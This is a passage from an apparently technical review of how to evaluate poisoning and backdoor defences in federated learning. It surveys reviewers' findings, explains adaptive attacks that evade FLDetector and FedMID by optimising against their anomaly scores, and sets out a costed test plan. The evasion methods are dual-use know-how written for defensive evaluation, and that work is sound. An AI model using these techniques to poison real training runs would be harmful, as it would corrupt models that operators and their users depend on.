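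Tramèr and colleagues also ask for a consistent loss, one where a better value always means a stronger attack. This is harder to achieve in federated learning. Someone attacking a finished classifier optimises the image that the classifier will see. A malicious client optimises its own model in one round, but the harm appears in the global model, after averaging with honest models over many rounds. The client can minimise its loss and still have no effect on the global model, so evaluators need to measure the harm in both the client's model and the global model.

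The tester should also check that the loss has a usable slope. FedMID's final weight lacks one because a client whose rescaled normality is below about 0.38 usually gets zero weight, and a slight improvement leaves it at zero. Gradient descent on the weight would therefore make no progress. The attacker should instead optimise the anomaly scores used to compute the weight, which do respond to small changes.

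Tests on adversarial examples can detect a broken attack by allowing changes so large that a working attack must succeed. In one defence's original evaluation, the attacker could change every MNIST pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the attacks failed to bring accuracy to zero. Changes of that size can turn every image the same solid grey, so the attacks must have been inadequate. The nearest equivalent in federated learning is to run the attack without the defence. If the attack does no harm under plain averaging, its failure against a filter doesn't show that the filter works.

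*Obfuscated Gradients* suggests running many attacks and counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, but this rule needs changing for federated learning. It is fair when the attacker can choose an attack for each image, but a federated attacker has to commit to one before it knows how the training run will turn out. Suppose ten attacks are equally strong and their results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The most harmful attack in each run will look about 3 points worse than it really is. Evaluators should therefore average each attack over several runs before picking the worst. With five runs per attack, the worst average still exaggerates the harm by about 1.4 points, so they should then repeat that attack on new random seeds.

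### What reviewers found in federated evaluations

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveys 50 papers that propose defences, retests three of the defences and identifies six common weaknesses. It extends a 2023 workshop paper by four of the same researchers.

| Practice | Share of papers | Result on retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST | About 30% | With the trimmed mean, an attack cost under 1% of accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
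| Using IID data | About 50% | As clients' data grew more uneven, accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 80% to 59% |
| Using single gradient steps instead of FedAvg | About 40% | Slower training gave attackers more time and cost more accuracy |
| Testing only small federations | 76% | With over 300,000 clients, attacks by fewer than 2% of them had no effect even on plain averaging |
| Using simple attacks, such as flipped labels | About 40% | An adaptive attack got past FLDetector |
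| Reporting only overall accuracy | 96% | Under attack, most individual clients did worse than the overall figure |

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Khan and colleagues designed an attack that sends the predicted update plus a perturbation about as large as the usual prediction error. They tested it on 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and share of malicious clients. FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients in 30 of them and every malicious client in 20.

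Eight of those 20 were on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. FLDetector had also missed every malicious client on FEMNIST in a simpler test, so those eight are weak evidence about the adaptive attack. The detection rates also measure evasion, not harm. An attacker who sent exactly the predicted update would evade FLDetector completely but might do very little damage.

FedMID's evaluation avoids most of the weaknesses in the table, but it is still inconclusive because Han and colleagues left out the undefended control and tried only one penalty weight.

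Other reviewers think that evaluations make attackers too strong. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six backdoor attacks on plain averaging with 100 clients. The server picked ten clients at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Several attacks had worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but success varied widely between datasets under these practical ones. Several still did well on photographs and text, but most stayed weak on a set of hospital records.

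Chen and colleagues also object to reporting only the final round's attack success rate (ASR). They average it over the last 10% of rounds and also report its standard deviation and the accuracy on clean inputs. On shopping records, one backdoor reached a high ASR at only one proportion of malicious clients, and accuracy collapsed at that proportion, which an operator would notice.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, reports that realistic client participation exposes failures in recent defences. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because they measured attacks with no defence in place. Random participation gives attackers fewer chances, but it also deprives some defences of information they need. For example, FLDetector needs a history of updates from each client, and a phone that takes part in only a few rounds has almost none.

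### Setting up the attacker and the controls

Evaluators should first write down what the attacker knows and controls. This includes the server's rule and settings, the global models, any honest updates the attacker can see, its data, the number of malicious clients, how often the server selects them, and whether they can work together. A result applies only to that attacker and weaker ones. Krauß and colleagues found that papers share no definition of an adaptive attacker, so two claims of "adaptive robustness" may refer to very different tests.

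The next step is to make two comparisons with plain averaging. The first, the undefended control, runs the same attack without the defence to establish whether the attack is harmful at all. The second runs the most harmful attack the evaluators can find against plain averaging. An attacker facing no defence has no reason to disguise its model and can scale up its update as far as it likes. A defence may therefore be worth using even if an adaptive attack defeats it, provided that the need for disguise makes the attacker do less damage than it could against plain averaging.

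### Aiming and tuning the attack

The attacker should first optimise the score the defence computes. A substitute, such as distance from the global model, may penalise changes that the defence ignores or allow changes that it detects. Substitutes are still worth trying afterwards, because they can be easier to optimise. In Rieger and colleagues' tests of CrowdGuard, a penalty on weights hid the attack better than matching the features the defence inspects.

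Trying several penalty weights also helps to find a broken optimiser. Let $A$ be the attack's loss and $B$ the penalty, and suppose the attacker minimises $A + \lambda B$ exactly, once with weight $\lambda_1$ and once with a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each solution is the best one for its own weight, so

$$A_1 + \lambda_1 B_1 \le A_2 + \lambda_1 B_2, \qquad A_2 + \lambda_2 B_2 \le A_1 + \lambda_2 B_1 .$$

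Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(B_2 - B_1) \le 0$, so $B_2 \le B_1$. A larger λ therefore cannot increase the penalty at the optimum. If the measured penalty clearly rises with λ across runs that start from the same global model and data, the optimiser has failed and the results are not evidence about the defence.

An attacker who constrains $B$ can find attacks that minimising $A + \lambda B$ will miss for every fixed λ. Suppose the attacker could reach three models. One is fully harmful ($A = 0$, $B = 10$), one is harmless ($A = 10$, $B = 0$), and one is in between ($A = 6$, $B = 5$). For the intermediate model, $A + \lambda B$ is $6 + 5\lambda$. The harmful model's total is lower when λ is below 1.2, and the harmless model's is lower when λ is above 0.8, so no λ selects the intermediate model. If the server accepts anything with $B$ up to 5, that model is the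 best attack available. An attacker using fixed weights would conclude that the server catches every harmful model, but one who minimised $A$ subject to $B \le 5$ would find the intermediate model.

Evaluators should also try different combinations of reference model, layer and probe set, because the best weight for one combination may be wrong for another.

### What to record and report

In every round, the evaluators should save each client's anomaly score and the weight it received, and test each malicious model for harm before aggregation. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the filter caught a working attack or the penalty had already made the attack harmless.

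The main result should be a curve with one point for each penalty weight or limit, plotting the malicious clients' share of the total aggregation weight against the harm to the global model. The curve covers the range from an undisguised attack to a perfectly disguised one, whereas a single point could come from a badly chosen λ. The results should also show how much weight honest clients lost, since a server could stop any attack by rejecting almost every client.

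Several seeds are necessary because accuracy varies between training runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points, comparing two conditions with three runs each gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.5 points for the difference. That is too wide to establish a change like the 4.3-point drop that the adaptive attack caused on CIFAR-10. Five runs each narrow it to about ±2.9 points. Using the same data division and client selection in both conditions should narrow it further.

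The test should also cover several degrees of non-IID data and several shares of malicious clients. The method of dividing the data among clients matters. Khan and colleagues compared Dirichlet sampling with a common alternative that puts clients into groups and gives everyone in a group similar data. At the most uneven settings on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under the same attack was 75% with the grouped data and 59% with Dirichlet sampling.

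Finally, the researchers should publish the code for both the defence and the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that understanding what an implementation does was often more useful than understanding the theory behind it. FedMID's formula and pseudocode, for example, define the anomaly score slightly differently, so an attacker who wants to match it exactly needs the code.

### A test plan for FedMID

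The plan keeps Han and colleagues' main settings: ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 100 rounds, 20 clients (the server picks ten per round), four malicious clients and β = 0.5. Judging by their matching results, they appear to have used 500 noise probes, so the plan does too. The malicious clients make five passes through their data instead of one, so that the backdoor is more likely to work when there is no defence.

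To attack FedMID's score directly, the malicious client needs a set $H$ of honest models to compare itself with. It minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal L|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal L} \frac{1}{s_l}\, \operatorname*{median}_{j \in H}\, \mathrm{Dist}^{(l)}(\text{mal}, j) ,$$

where $\mathcal L$ contains every layer and the logits, and $s_l$ is a typical honest score at layer $l$. Dividing by $s_l$ stands in for FedMID's own scaling, which depends on the best and worst clients in the round. An attacker with full information uses the real honest models as $H$. A limited attacker trains several models honestly on data from the clients it controls and uses those.

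FedMID scores each round separately, so the evaluators can test attack variants on single rounds instead of full training runs. They can save the global model early, midway and late in training, then train one round of honest and malicious clients from each saved model. In each round, they record how harmful the malicious models are and how much weight FedMID gives them. They run each attack with seven settings, six using values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000 and one using a constraint that keeps the malicious client's score below the median honest client's.

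- FedMID's score, with real or stand-in honest models: 2 × 7 = 14 settings.
- Distance between features, with three reference models (the global model, the global model plus its last step, and an honestly trained model), one layer or all of them, and 64 or 500 new noise images at each step: 3 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 84 settings.
- Distance between parameters, with the same three reference models: 3 × 7 = 21 settings.

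That makes 119 settings for each of the two aims, untargeted and backdoor. Testing each setting from all three saved models takes 714 short training sessions. An ordinary full run has 1,000 sessions (100 rounds with ten clients each). Even if a malicious session takes five times as long as an honest one, the screening needs less computing time than four full runs.

Screening can't show how harm builds up over many rounds, so the strongest candidates go on to full training. They should include at least one from each of the three groups, in case the screening ranks the candidates inaccurately.

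| Stage | What the evaluators run | Seeds | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | No attack, under plain averaging and FedMID; a scaled, undisguised attack for each aim under plain averaging | 5 | 20 |
| Screening | 238 settings, one round at a time, from three saved models | – | None |
| Main test | The ordinary attack and the four best from screening, for each aim, under plain averaging and FedMID | 5 | 100 |
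| Confirmation | The worst attack for each aim, under both rules | 5 new | 20 |
| Conditions | The worst attack for each aim, under both rules, with β of 0.1, 0.5 or 10 and 10%, 20% or 30% malicious clients (eight new combinations); no attack at the two new values of β | 3 | 108 |
| Datasets | TinyImageNet and FEMNIST: no attack and the worst attack for each aim, under both rules | 5 | 60 |

The plan comes to 308 full runs. In each CIFAR-10 run, honest clients process about 2.5 million training images, equivalent to about 50 passes through the dataset, so the whole plan should take a few hundred hours on one modern graphics processor. The evaluators should repeat the screening whenever they change β, the share of malicious clients or the dataset, because the best λ may change.

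The plan stops at 30% malicious clients because FedMID assumes that attackers don't outnumber honest clients in a round. If eight of the 20 clients were malicious, random selection would give them a majority in about one round in 12, and a successful attack in those rounds would only confirm that the assumption matters. With six malicious clients, the 30% limit, this happens in about one round in 200.

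### Reading the results

| Malicious model before averaging | Its weight under FedMID | Global model under plain averaging | Global model under FedMID | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Near zero | Harmed | Unharmed | FedMID stopped a working attack |
| Harmful | Its normal share or more | Harmed | Harmed | The attack beat FedMID |
| Harmful | Its normal share or more | Unharmed | Unharmed | Averaging diluted the attack, and FedMID made no difference |
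| Harmful | Near zero | Unharmed | Unharmed | FedMID detected the attack but had no harm to prevent |
| Harmless | Any | Unharmed | Unharmed | The attack failed by itself |

A harmless malicious model in one run shows only that this attack failed, but the same result across the whole curve can support the defence. Krauß and colleagues say a defence should create an "adversarial dilemma", in which the attacker can't be both effective and well disguised. FedMID has probably created that dilemma if the undisguised models are harmful, the disguised models are harmless, and no setting of λ or the constraint yields a model that is both harmful and accepted. This conclusion holds only if the optimiser has passed its checks.

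The evaluators should set numerical thresholds before they start. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, strong support for the claim that FedMID is robust could require an ASR above 90% in the malicious models, above 80% in the undefended control, and within 5 points of a clean model's ASR when FedMID is used. An ASR above 50% under FedMID would refute the claim. The evaluators should report a result in between, such as 30%, as partial protection.

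Han and colleagues claim that untargeted attacks cause only a minimal loss of accuracy. A tuned attack that lowered accuracy by, say, ten points would refute this, but FedMID could still be useful. To find out, the evaluators should compare FedMID's accuracy under the attack that lowers it most with plain averaging's accuracy under the scaled attack. If FedMID's accuracy is no higher, it gives no protection against an attacker who adapts to whatever the server runs.

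### How strong an attacker to assume

Fenaux and colleagues justify giving their attacker full information by pointing out that cryptographers design for the worst case. A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on guesses about who might attack, and it still holds if an attacker later finds a way to see more.

The opposing case comes from *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, including two Google researchers. They studied untargeted attacks on large networks of phones. Published attacks often assume that at least 20% of clients are malicious. For an application with a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25% would be 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 each. Someone with that many phones could make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper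 limit for attackers who can only alter training data, and 0.01% for those who can alter the model itself. For Gboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million.

At those levels they found even plain averaging "highly robust", but not all their results support this. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients altered their models. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a commercial service. They make a stronger case for simple defences. With measures such as a limit on the size of updates, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

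Chen and colleagues argue that using honest clients' updates is impractical for an attacker, because a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest client to finish training and could then miss the server's deadline. They also argue that attacks lasting several rounds in a row are nearly impossible, and put the chance of a five-round attack at 1 in 100,000 if the server picks 10% of clients each round. That is only the chance that one particular client is picked in all five rounds. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one is picked in each of five successive rounds is about 13%.

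Both sides accept that the attacker may know the server's rule, so neither gives a reason to skip adaptive tests. They disagree mainly about how many clients the attacker controls and whether it can see honest updates. The attacker's share of clients depends heavily on the setting. In a consortium of 20 hospitals, a single compromised member is 5% of the clients, 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for phones. They argue that such attacks are unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but their experiments don't test this judgement about incentives and security practices. Their study also leaves out backdoors, and Chen and colleagues found that several of these remained effective under practical conditions.

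Each approach can mislead. A defence that fails against an attacker with full information may still be adequate for a phone keyboard, and insisting on the stronger guarantee has drawbacks. Fenaux and colleagues' combined defences needed clean data on the server and lost some accuracy. Testing only against a limited attacker could leave a hospital consortium with a defence that one intruder can break.

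The FedMID plan includes both attackers so that the evaluators can measure how much access to the real honest models helps the attack. If only the attacker with that access succeeds, FedMID's designers can still claim robustness against clients who can't see one another's updates. If the attacker with stand-in models also succeeds, the attack doesn't require seeing honest updates, though it may still depend on how many clients the attacker controls.

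### When defence designers write the attack

Researchers who propose a defence usually write the adaptive attack too, and they have a reason to stop working on it as soon as it fails, because a stronger attack could weaken their result or make the paper unpublishable. Even careful researchers are likely to put more effort into the defence. Researchers who propose attacks have the opposite incentive, which may help explain the large shares of malicious clients and guaranteed participation that Chen and colleagues criticise.

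Tools can automate only part of this work. AutoAdapt finds the penalty weights automatically, but someone still has to decide which quantities to constrain. Tramèr and colleagues go further, arguing that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Defence designers can make their results more credible by fixing the tuning budget in advance, giving the attack as many trials as the defence had, and publishing the failed attempts as well as the best one. Having another group write the attack is better still, because that group gains from finding a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered to share their code or adversarial examples. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.
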